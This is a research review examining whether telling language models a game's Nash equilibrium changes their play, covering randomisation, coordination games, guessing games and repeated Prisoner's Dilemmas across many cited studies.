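Reasoning made this worse. Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned. Many of the replies described an imaginary coin or die. A keyword search found the outcome of an imagined draw in about 65% of Gemma 4's replies, but the draws always favoured the more likely letter, and Gemma 4 never chose the other one.

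Earlier models behaved the same way. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025; a different Yang) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. All eight models switched from almost never answering "1" to almost always answering it at around 50%. Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro to its highest temperature, which makes word choice more random, changed almost nothing. The switch even overrode strong preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose "sun" over "moon" when each was supposed to have a 50% chance, but when "sun" came first and was supposed to have a 49% chance, the model never chose it.

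Part of the cause is the training that teaches models to follow instructions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared models before and after this training and found that it makes the collapse onto one answer worse. The same models could describe the whole distribution accurately in a single reply.

These results suggest that a model told that the equilibrium is to play Left 40% of the time, but given no way to randomise, would probably play Right every time, even if it accepted the statement completely. Stating an equilibrium with unequal probabilities would then have much the same effect as naming a single action, and an opponent could easily exploit a model that always played that action.

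### Supplying the randomness

Foster's models followed the probabilities well once they had a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. To choose a letter 30% of the time, a model can request a number and pick that letter if the number is below 0.3. The models used the tool for nearly every decision, and their errors fell to about the level expected from sampling noise alone.

A model can randomise without an outside tool. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string of characters and then use it to make the choice. The models worked out their own ways of doing this. A common one was to add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options, and use the remainder. For example, the string "x7Q" has the codes 120, 55 and 81, which add up to 256. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the model would play paper if 0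 stands for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.

The method works because no string is the obvious right answer, so the model's ordinary variation in word choice affects the result. When Misaki and Akiba asked for a 30/70 split, the method reduced their measure of the mismatch between requested and observed frequencies by 85% to 98% in five models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to matching a computer's random-number generator. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often got the arithmetic wrong.

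They also tried the method in Rock Paper Scissors against ten programs designed to detect patterns. Only the programs saw the full record of play. Over 100 rounds per opponent, the model's average score stayed near zero, which is the most an equilibrium strategy can guarantee. The model lost points when the prompt only told it to choose randomly, and lost consistently when it could choose as it liked. The failures in Foster's task without the tool therefore show that stating a probability does not lead a model to find a method for following it, not that models can't randomise at all.

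### Working out the mix and then picking one action

In a game, a model also has to decide to use the randomness. Foster's other experiment used the lopsided version of Matching Pennies. The table gives the prizes as multiples of the base amount, with Row's prize first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

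Suppose Row plays Top with probability *p*. Column then expects *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, from Left and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from Right. These are equal only when *p* is 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row expects *kq* + (1 − *q*) from Top and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from Bottom. These are equal when *kq* = 1, so *q* is 1/*k*.

The game prompt stated no equilibrium, so these results only allow inferences about the effect of stating one. Without the tool, the models mostly played one action as Row. But Foster also read a sample of 68 replies, and in many of them the model had worked out the equilibrium. The correct mix appeared in all 16 replies from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8, and 17 of 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5 playing Column. The models then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since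 I have to pick one," and chose Top. Models that chose Right as Column often cited its larger share in the equilibrium mix.

These models had already worked out the equilibrium, so stating it would have told them nothing new. Presenting the probabilities as instructions to follow might still have helped, but the prescribed-probability task gives little reason to expect that without a tool.

Their argument is defensible for a single game. If the opponent plays the equilibrium, both actions earn the same on average, and the prompt described a one-time decision. But when many people use the same model, someone who has played against one copy can predict what the next will do. With reasoning and no tool, two copies of Gemma 4 playing Row at *k* = 8 chose the same action 99% of the time when given the same prompt, compared with 50% in equilibrium.

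Yang and Zhang similarly found that models could work out the correct mix, but none played it. In one of their games, for example, the player who wants to match should choose heads 40% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched abruptly from one action to the other as the equilibrium probability passed 50%, while the other three models followed irregular patterns.

The models were less likely to look for a mix when the game was presented as a business story. A start-up chooses between a luxury product and an affordable one while a large competitor tries to match its choice. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the products match. In equilibrium, it chooses luxury 60% of the time. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the competitor would expect it to choose the affordable product for the larger payoff,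 so it settled on luxury as the less obvious choice. A competitor that anticipated this reasoning would also choose luxury and leave the start-up with nothing. Stating the equilibrium here would give the model a mix it had not worked out.

### How much an opponent could gain

When Foster's models had the random-number tool, they followed prescribed probabilities closely, but not all of them used it in the game. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for the prescribed-probability task and the game, first without the tool and then with it. It also shows how often the models used the tool at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, and how much an informed opponent gained, as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff.

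| Model | Error in the task | Error in the game | Tool use in the game | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 | 17.3 → 2.2 | 99% | 25.8% → −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 19.5 → 4.8 | 85% | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 → 1.0 | 25.2 → 5.4 | 94% | 56.2% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 → 1.4 | 22.2 → 8.5 | 62% | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 | 17.1 → 12.0 | 62% | 15.9% → 6.6% |
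| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 → 0.9 | 18.5 → 19.1 | 7% | 24.1% → 11.1% |

The last column shows exploitability. For each version of the prompt, Foster used half of a model's replies to find the opponent's best action and the other half to measure what that action earned. With the tool, the opponent's gains against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were too small to distinguish from zero, but the other four models remained exploitable.

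Gemma 4 followed prescribed probabilities almost perfectly with the tool, but in the game it hardly ever requested a number once Row's large prize made one action attractive. It did use the tool in 98% of decisions at *k* = 2, so the opponent's average gain still fell. For a model like this, the missing step is deciding to randomise. A stated equilibrium might prompt that decision, as it seems to have done for the strong models in Yang's horse race, but nobody has tried it in this game.

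Using the tool isn't enough if the probabilities are wrong. Even with the tool, Nemotron played Left as Column about 31% of the time at *k* = 8, when the equilibrium is 12.5%. A Row player who always plays Top would then earn an average of 3.1 times the base amount, compared with 1.9 times in equilibrium. Stating the correct probability could help here for a different reason, because it would replace the model's incorrect one.

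### Even frequencies without unpredictable play

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's study, the prompt for Matching Pennies stated the equilibrium as "Unique mixed Nash at 50/50". In direct mode, the three larger models ended with average Nash distances between 0.00 and 0.06, which looks like excellent equilibrium play, while Llama-3 8B ended at 0.43.

The larger models' distances are too small for random play. Two players choosing at random would rarely show heads exactly 25 times in 50 rounds, and their distance would average about 0.13. The models matched the frequencies by alternating between heads and tails, as in the greedy runs where player A beat its copy at a distance of zero.

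The problem also occurred with ordinary sampling, which, unlike greedy decoding, can produce a random mix. When different models played each other this way, pairs of larger models stayed within a distance of 0.04, but player A finished as much as 64 points ahead, and a lead of more than about 28 would be unusual between two random players. With chain of thought, player B had the advantage in 11 of the 12 pairings. A player could gain an advantage without understanding the game, because two synchronised patterns can favour one side by accident.

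In Foster's prescribed-probability task, seeing earlier choices encouraged the models to alternate. When asked to choose a named letter with 50% probability ten times in a row, with the previous choices visible, five of the six models chose it 49% to 55% of the time. They did this by switching letters between 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas random choice would produce that balance in about 12. At a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. It was matching a fixed count, which makes the last few choices in a sequence especially easy to predict.

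A 50/50 split can also hide a pattern without any record of play. In Foster's game at *k* = 2, the equilibrium is 50/50 for both players, and Gemma 4, playing as Row, chose Top exactly 50% of the time. It did so because it chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and half the prompts listed Top first. An opponent who knew the order of the options could win the larger prize every time, even though the totals alone would show nothing to exploit.

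Alternation is less useful when the equilibrium isn't 50/50. Twelve of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's 48 random games had only a mixed equilibrium, often with probabilities such as 17% or 75%, and the prompts didn't state the equilibrium. Across these twelve games, the average distance from equilibrium was about 0.5 for the three larger models and 0.9 for the 8B model. The paper's claim that no model came near an equilibrium in any of them is too strong, since Qwen2.5 72B averaged 0.11 and 0.12 in two, about as close as random sampling allows. But the contrast with Matching Pennies is still large.

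The stated equilibrium may not explain that contrast, because the two sets of games also differ in other ways. Matching Pennies is famous, its prompt used the familiar names, and a player can match its equilibrium frequencies by simply alternating. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the equilibrium statement only from the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their data don't show whether the models would have alternated in Matching Pennies if the prompt hadn't stated "50/50".

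## What the statement says about the other players

An equilibrium statement describes what every player does, so a model that reads one may change its move because it now predicts different moves from the others. For a player who only wants points, a new prediction is a reason to change only if the best move depends on what the others do. This is true of guessing games and coordination games, though not of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In those games, a true statement can still be bad advice if the other players don't act on it.

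### Guessing two thirds of the average

In Guess 2/3 of the Average, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Suppose nine of ten players pick 0 and the tenth picks 30. The average is 3, so the target is 2. The nine miss it by 2 and the tenth misses it by 28. The tenth player would lose with any other number above 0 too, so 0 is the best choice when everyone else picks 0, and everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium. (If the players may only pick whole numbers, everyone picking 1 is an equilibrium as well. A single player who drops to 0 moves the target to 0.6, which is closer to 1.)

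Picking 0 is a poor choice if the others pick higher numbers. A player who expects random guesses, with an average of 50, should pick about 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that far should pick about 22, and so on down to 0. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the equilibrium assumes all players are rational and all of them know this. People usually stop after a step or two. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with 2,423 people whose average choice was 36.2, which puts the target at about 24. A player who picked 0 after learning the equilibrium would have lost to anyone who picked 24.

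With only two players, a player doesn't need to predict the other's choice. The target is always below the average of the two numbers, so the lower number wins and 0 can't lose. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses this difference from larger games to study what people believe about their opponents. A model might still need to be told that 0 is the answer, but a forecast of the other player's choice wouldn't help it.

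### What GPT-4o did with a forecast

Huang and colleagues tried giving a model such forecasts. Their benchmark, GAMA-Bench, has eight games, and in the guessing game ten copies of a model normally play 20 rounds. In a short appendix, they varied what GPT-4o knew about the other players:

| Description of the other players | GPT-4o's choices |
|---|---|
| They are smart and will always choose 0 | 0 in the first round and in every later round |
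| They are smart | Not 0 in the first round, but 0 within a few rounds |
| They are stupid and will choose random numbers | Random numbers |

They report these results only in words and don't say how many runs they made or which numbers GPT-4o chose. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer models, so it is mainly of historical interest.

The forecast could do little to improve GPT-4o's play after the first few rounds. In the ordinary game, with no description of the other players, GPT-4o already scored 94.3 out of 100, which corresponds to an average choice of about 6. A player who started at 33 and cut its number by a third each round would average 5. With the forecast of 0, GPT-4o did not have to spend the early rounds learning from results.

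It is also unclear whether GPT-4o reasoned from the forecast to a best response. When the others always choose 0, the best response is also 0, so a model could do well by copying the number in the prompt. GPT-4o failed to work out the best response when the others choose at random, which requires multiplying 50 by two thirds. The answer is about 33, or 32 if the player allows for its own effect on the average of ten numbers.

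"The others will always choose 0" is also a stronger claim than "the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0". The equilibrium statement includes the number but isn't a prediction that anyone will choose it. Its effect on GPT-4o might therefore have fallen between the effects of the first two descriptions.

Stating the equilibrium would probably have helped GPT-4o more in a less famous version of the game. When the target is above the average, such as four thirds of it, the equilibrium is for everyone to choose 100. GPT-4o scored between 46 and 77 with six multipliers above 1, and between 89 and 99 with six multipliers below 1. It may play the usual game well partly because that version is familiar.

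### How sure a stag hunter has to be

The guessing game has one well-known equilibrium that people seldom reach at once. A Stag Hunt has two that are easy to see, and the difficulty is choosing between them. Here are the payoffs from the version that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

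Both players hunting hare is an equilibrium as well as both hunting stag, because a player who switches to stag alone drops from 3 to 0. The stag equilibrium is Pareto-better, but hare is safe. Let *p* be the probability that the other player hunts stag. Hunting stag is worth more than hunting hare only if

$$4p + 0\,(1-p) > 3, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{3}{4}$$

A small doubt can therefore be enough to change the best response. Suppose Row is 90% sure that Column will hunt stag. Hunting stag is worth 3.6, so Row should do it. Both players then read "Both players hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium", and Row thinks there is a one in four chance that Column will take this as a cue to hunt hare. The probability that Column hunts stag falls to 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%, and hunting stag is worth only 2.7, so Row should hunt hare. If Column reasons the same way, both earn 3 instead of 4,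 and neither can do better by switching alone. The statement led both players to the worse outcome even though it was true and didn't mislead them about the payoffs.

Naming the stag equilibrium could do the reverse. A player who sees only a 60% chance that the other player will hunt stag should hunt hare. But if the statement makes them think the other player will probably follow it, their estimate can rise above the three quarters needed to make stag the better choice.

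All this depends on who has read the statement. If Row alone reads it, Column's choice can't have changed, and Row has no new reason to hunt hare. If both read it but each believes that only they did, neither has a new reason to hunt hare. Even if Row knows that Column has read it, Row must also consider whether Column knows that Row has. If Column thinks Row never saw the statement, Column has no reason to expect Row to move differently, or to do so in response. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

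People don't seem to need full common knowledge of a recommendation to coordinate on it. In the Stag Hunt experiment in *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, most participants failed to reach the better equilibrium when nobody recommended an action. With a recommendation, most of them always reached it, whether the recommendation was common knowledge or only "almost common knowledge".

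When two copies of a model play each other, both usually receive the same prompt, but the prompt may not include this fact. A model given an equilibrium statement then has to guess whether the other player was given it too. Adding a sentence such as "The other player has received these same instructions" would remove this uncertainty.

### Knowing that the other player is a copy

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash*, instead told 13 models that their counterparts were running the same model, then had them play single-round games without communication. With this information, a model can predict the other player's choice from its own. The researchers scored each pair's total payoff on a scale from −1 (the worst possible total) to 1 (the best possible total), where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium (one in which both players use the same strategy).

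Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. In Stag Hunt and a public goods game, the much smaller Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B reached 0.7 to 0.9. But in games where the players had to choose different actions, three small models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. Two copies of a model that reason alike tend to choose the same action, which works well in Stag Hunt but not in these games.

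Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test a prompt without the sentence about copies, so these scores don't show that the sentence helped. The small models may have hunted stag only because 4 is the largest number in such a table. The failures do suggest, though, that an equilibrium statement such as "Player 1 takes A and Player 2 takes B" could help two identical reasoners by giving them different roles.

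### Options that stand out

Players who can't communicate often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out. If two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize for matching, there are 100 equally good ways to match, but people tend to pick 1, 50 or 100. Knowing what stands out to models when the prompt doesn't name an equilibrium helps us judge what naming one could add.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put this to more than 20 models, using 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One instruction was just to pick an answer, another was to guess what a partner would pick, and a third was to coordinate with the partner. The main measure is the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If *n* players choose among several options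 and *m*<sub>*j*</sub> of them choose option *j*, that chance is

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If ten players split 6, 3 and 1 over three options, the chance that two players drawn at random chose the same option is (30 + 6 + 0)/90, or 40%. Aharon and colleagues multiply this chance by the number of options so that questions with different numbers of options can be compared.

When asked only to pick an option, the models matched each other more often than people did. Their lead shrank when the task was to guess or to coordinate. On the Nottingham questions people did clearly better, because the models relied on cues such as an option's central position while people used cultural associations. Telling the models to choose the option most salient to humans had little effect, but telling them to choose the most culturally relevant one raised their coordination to the human level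 or above.

More reasoning didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list. Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the lists, so two players who both did this could choose different answers.

Cobben and colleagues saw the same weakness in their coordination scenarios. In the example about hospitals choosing a technical standard, Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose Alpha because it came first in the alphabet and in the story. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, matching fell by 10.5 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's matching rate fell from 69% to 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

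Naming an equilibrium would avoid this problem, because both players would read the same option whatever the order of their lists. The benefit should be greatest for pairs of different models, which share fewer habits. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated much better than mixed groups. When Cobben and colleagues matched each model's choices with those of the other models, success in the coordination scenarios was 7.5 points lower than when each model played a copy of itself.

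### Advice to a player and news about the opponent

Cobben and colleagues also tested ways of improving outcomes by adding a sentence or two to the end of each story. Some additions told the player what to do and others told the player what the opponent would do, whereas an equilibrium statement combines the two. The researchers wrote the additions in four styles and tried them on six models. The action they inserted always came from an outcome that is good for both players, which meant cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, hunting stag in a Stag Hunt, and giving way in Chicken.

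In the mediator version, "a respected independent mediator" had privately recommended the action to the player. In the message version, the other party had written to say that it would take the action, and in the contract version a binding agreement committed the other party to it. (Two more versions changed the incentives, with a fine for not taking the action or a payment for taking it.)

Without any addition, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62% of the time. The mediator raised this by 31 percentage points, to 93%, while contracts raised it by only 3 points. The share of games that ended at an equilibrium rose by 8 points with messages and 10 with contracts but fell by 2 with the mediator.

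Much of this would make sense if the models chose best responses to what they had read about the opponent. In a Stag Hunt, a player who expects the opponent to hunt stag does best to hunt stag too, so reading this should help. But in Chicken, the best response to an opponent who will give way is to stand firm. Each player read that the other would give way, and often both stood firm and crashed. Crashes rose from 6% of Chicken games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

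The models' reasoning in those crashes may have been sound, since standing firm would be safe if a contract really did bind the opponent to give way. But each prompt described only the opponent's contract and didn't tell the model that it was supposed to be bound too. The crashes happened because both models were told that the other would give way, and by standing firm in response, each made the other's forecast false.

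A carelessly worded equilibrium statement could cause the same problem. If both players' prompts for a game of Chicken include the sentence "It is a Nash equilibrium for you to stand firm and your opponent to give way", both statements are true, but the players will crash if they both follow them. The wording "Row stands firm and Column gives way" gives them compatible roles, provided that each player knows whether it is Row or Column.

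The mediator's success can't be due only to better forecasts of the other players' moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is never the best response, whatever a player expects the other to do. These games make up about a third of the benchmark, so if every scenario counts equally, an overall rate of 93% requires mutual cooperation in at least three quarters of them. The models evidently took the advice even when it went against their own payoffs. The mediator's wording probably helped, since it praised the action for balancing the organisation's interests with "systemic stability", and one variant appealed to the greater good. A bare equilibrium statement lacks this praise and the mediator's authority.

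### People with a recommended equilibrium

Economists have run experiments in which they recommend one of several equilibria to people. Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties*, used this game:

| | Y chooses a | Y chooses b | Y chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X chooses a** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X chooses b** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **X chooses c** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

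Matching on any letter is an equilibrium, and matching on *a* is best for both players. Unlike a Stag Hunt, this game has no safe choice, so players have no obvious reason to choose anything but *a*. Yet when van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio recommended *b* in a similar game (*Credible assignments in coordination games*, 1992), 48% of the players followed the recommendation, according to Kuang and colleagues. In a different game, 31% followed a recommendation to play a poorer equilibrium (Brandts and Macleod, *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play*, 1995).

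Players can earn less when half of them follow advice than when all or none of them do. Suppose that 48% choose *b* in the game above and the rest choose *a*. Two random players then match only about half the time, and each earns 2.77 on average, compared with 5 if everyone followed the advice and 6 if everyone ignored it. A player who knew these percentages should choose *a*, which is worth 3.12 on average, against 2.40 for *b*. *b* is better only when more than 6 in 11 of the others (about 55%) choose it.

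People also don't always follow a recommendation to play an equilibrium. Brandts and Macleod found that people did not follow recommendations to play "imperfect" equilibria, in which at least one player's strategy stops being a best response as soon as there is a slight chance that somebody will make a mistake. *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005) found that groups of four were hard to steer to an equal outcome with the highest total payoff. The models that followed Cobben and colleagues' mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be more likely than people to follow recommendations, but the games and the wording differ too much for a direct comparison.

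The source of the advice matters to people as well. In another version of their game, Kuang and colleagues added a third person who made no choice but earned money only if both players chose *b*. Advice to choose *b* was less effective from this person than from an outsider with nothing at stake. Players apparently wondered why somebody would recommend the poorer option, and perhaps also whether the other player would be suspicious. When outsiders recommended *a*, 95% of the players followed the advice.

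### Naming one of several equilibria to a model

No published study appears to have taken a game with several equilibria, told language models that a particular one is the Nash equilibrium, or a Nash equilibrium, and compared their play with and without that statement. Cobben and colleagues' mediator comes closest. It recommends stag to both players in a Stag Hunt, which picks out one of the two equilibria. But it never calls the outcome an equilibrium or mentions the other player's part in it.

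There would be room to measure an effect. In Cobben and colleagues' 317 Stag Hunt stories, without any intervention, both players took the risky option (the better equilibrium) 57% of the time and both took the safe one (the poorer equilibrium) 19% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases, their choices didn't match. The models differed widely, with GPT-5.2 reaching the better equilibrium in 31% of the stories and the poorer one in 42%, while Gemini 3 Flash reached the better one in 85%.

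A useful experiment would name the hare equilibrium in some prompts, the stag equilibrium in others and neither in the rest. It would also vary whether the prompt says the other player has read the same sentence. If naming hare reduces stag hunting only when the prompt says the other player has read the sentence, the model is probably using it to predict what the other player will do. If the effect is just as large when the prompt says the other player hasn't read it, the model is more likely treating the named action as advice.

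## Repeated games and the stated equilibrium as a reference point

In a repeated game, players can base later moves on earlier ones, so one player may punish the other's defection in later rounds. Both players defecting is the equilibrium of the stage game, which is a single round. The repeated game can have other equilibria, including some in which both players cooperate in every round. A prompt that states only the stage-game equilibrium is accurate for a single round but may omit other equilibria of the repeated game the model is playing.

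### When cooperation is an equilibrium too

Two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. After each round, the game continues with probability *δ*, so nobody knows which round will be the last. A point in the next round is worth *δ* times as much as a point now, because the players may never reach that round. A point two rounds away is worth *δ*² times as much, and so on.

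Suppose both players follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and defecting forever after that. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, because the other player will never cooperate again:

$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

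Cooperating is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives

$$3 \ge 5(1-\delta) + \delta = 5 - 4\delta, \qquad \text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Cooperation holds if the next round counts at least half as much as the present one. Defecting gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). At *δ* = ½ the players can expect one more round on average, so the gain and loss cancel out. The threat of permanent defection is believable because once both players expect defection, defecting is each one's best response. For the same reason, constant defection remains an equilibrium whatever *δ* is.

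In one prompt from *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), the game has these payoffs and a 70% chance of continuing after each round. Against a grim-trigger player, constant cooperation earns an average of 10 points and defecting about 7.3. If the chance were 40%, cooperation would earn 5 and defecting about 5.7.

### A known last round

The argument fails if both players know that the game ends after, say, round 10. In round 10, neither player's choice can affect later rounds, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 10 whatever happens before it, cooperating in round 9 gains nothing, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) formally proves a similar result for a related game in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to help another. If the last round is known,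 never helping is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only one in which every player's strategy remains a best response after any history of play.

Models seldom follow this reasoning all the way back to the first round. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), five models played each other in the same Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, while the other four models still cooperated in every round. Last-round defection doesn't even require backward induction, since defecting in a final round gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

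Newer models differ from one another in the same way. In the ten-round games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in about 57% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed more when the end was uncertain than when the number of rounds was fixed. But in an announced final round, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature setting.

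The statement "The Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect" is a fair description of a ten-round game with a known end, but it is incomplete if the game is likely enough to continue. A model that cooperates in an announced last round has departed from equilibrium, at least if points are its only payoff, but cooperation may be consistent with equilibrium when the end is unknown.

### Measuring cooperation against the wrong game

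Researchers can make this mistake too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier version that compared cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the equilibrium for a known last round. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts never told the players that. The models cooperated in roughly 90% of their valid moves and kept cooperating to the end. The corrected paper no longer counts this as a departure from equilibrium, because cooperating can be an equilibrium when players think the game is likely to continue.

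The same objection applies to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, whose prompt gave no number of rounds. They call the larger models' constant cooperation "a complete failure to play Nash", but their Nash distance measures only how far play was from the stage-game equilibrium. It doesn't show that play was far from every equilibrium of the repeated game.

Two players who always cooperate have not necessarily reached an equilibrium. If one of them would cooperate whatever happens, they are not in equilibrium, because the other could defect every round and earn 5 instead of 3 each time. Whether they are in equilibrium depends on how each would respond to a defection, and their play doesn't show this if neither ever defects.

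A more careful prompt could say, "In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. If the game is likely enough to continue, cooperating in every round can also be part of an equilibrium." The shorter version may have lowered the players' payoffs in Vidler and Walsh's 100-round game, where cooperation collapsed when the prompt included it. Whether that version described the game correctly depends on whether the copies of the model knew when the game would end.

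### One statement, different opponents

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did see how their larger models respond to defection, because they also had different models play each other (cross-play). They ran every pairing ten times in each order, with the same equilibrium statement in every Prisoner's Dilemma prompt. These are the average Nash distances in direct mode, which were the same whichever model was player A:

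| Pairing | Nash distance after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B | 0.07 |
| Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B | 0.09 |
| Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B | 0.07 |
| Any two of the three larger models | 2.00 |

A distance of 0.09 allows about three cooperative moves by either player in 50 rounds. So the larger models, which always cooperated with each other, almost always defected against the 8B model. All the players had read "Nash: both defect", so that sentence can't explain the difference between the pairings, and the opponent's moves had more effect on play.

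The statement could still have contributed. A model that has read "both defect" might be quicker to treat an opponent's early defections as a settled policy. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the statement only in self-play, so we don't know whether the larger models would have taken longer to start defecting against the 8B model without the statement.

These results weaken the claim that the larger models failed to play Nash. The larger models cooperated with cooperators and defected against a defector, which is what an equilibrium with cooperation requires. They may have done so for a simpler reason, such as copying whichever action was most common in the record of earlier rounds. Since the 8B model defected almost constantly, its games don't show how the larger models would respond to a single defection.

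The 8B model played close to the stated equilibrium and scored only about 50 to 65 points, while two larger models scored 150 each. Its partners would probably have kept cooperating if it had cooperated too, so the stage-game equilibrium was a poor guide for a player told to maximise its payoff over many rounds.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the 8B model's defection as contagious in mixed populations, but they tested only pairs. Chain of thought weakened both patterns, with large differences between runs.

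### What models do when nobody names an equilibrium

A game shows a player's responses only to the situations that come up in it. Pal and colleagues therefore asked each of their five models for a move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, 50 times per situation. They inferred each model's strategy from its answers and checked whether two players using that strategy would be in equilibrium. Their prompts did not name the game or an equilibrium.

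All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and all but Llama 3.3 70B always defected after the other player had exploited them. All five strategies were equilibria in a game that never ends, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's were equilibria in a game with a 1% chance of stopping after each round.

Claude Sonnet 4's strategy narrowly misses being an equilibrium. It defected after being exploited but went back to cooperating after a round of mutual defection. An opponent who always defects against it alternates between earning 5 points and 1, an average of 3, the same as it would earn by always cooperating. But with a 1% chance of stopping after each round, constant defection earns about 301 points and constant cooperation 300, because the 5 comes first.

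When the prompt gave the chance of stopping, Llama used grim trigger at every value from 1% to 50%. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in all these cases, though 50% is exactly the threshold derived above. Claude's strategy didn't change. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less as the expected game got shorter, which is sensible, but their strategies were not equilibria. Whether a model adjusts to the chance of stopping therefore doesn't show whether it is playing an equilibrium.

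Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt had a far larger effect. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched from cooperating to defecting almost always, which is the stage-game equilibrium, even though the sentence didn't name an equilibrium. Llama and GPT-5 remained willing to cooperate.

### Reasoning agents and the choice between equilibria

Theory gives some reason to expect reasoning agents to reach an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine which one. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies agents that learn to predict their opponents' strategies from past play and whose own plans approach best responses. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, these agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. That equilibrium could be constant cooperation or constant defection.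 An agent that predicts only the next move and picks the best reply for that round alone should end up at an equilibrium of the stage game.

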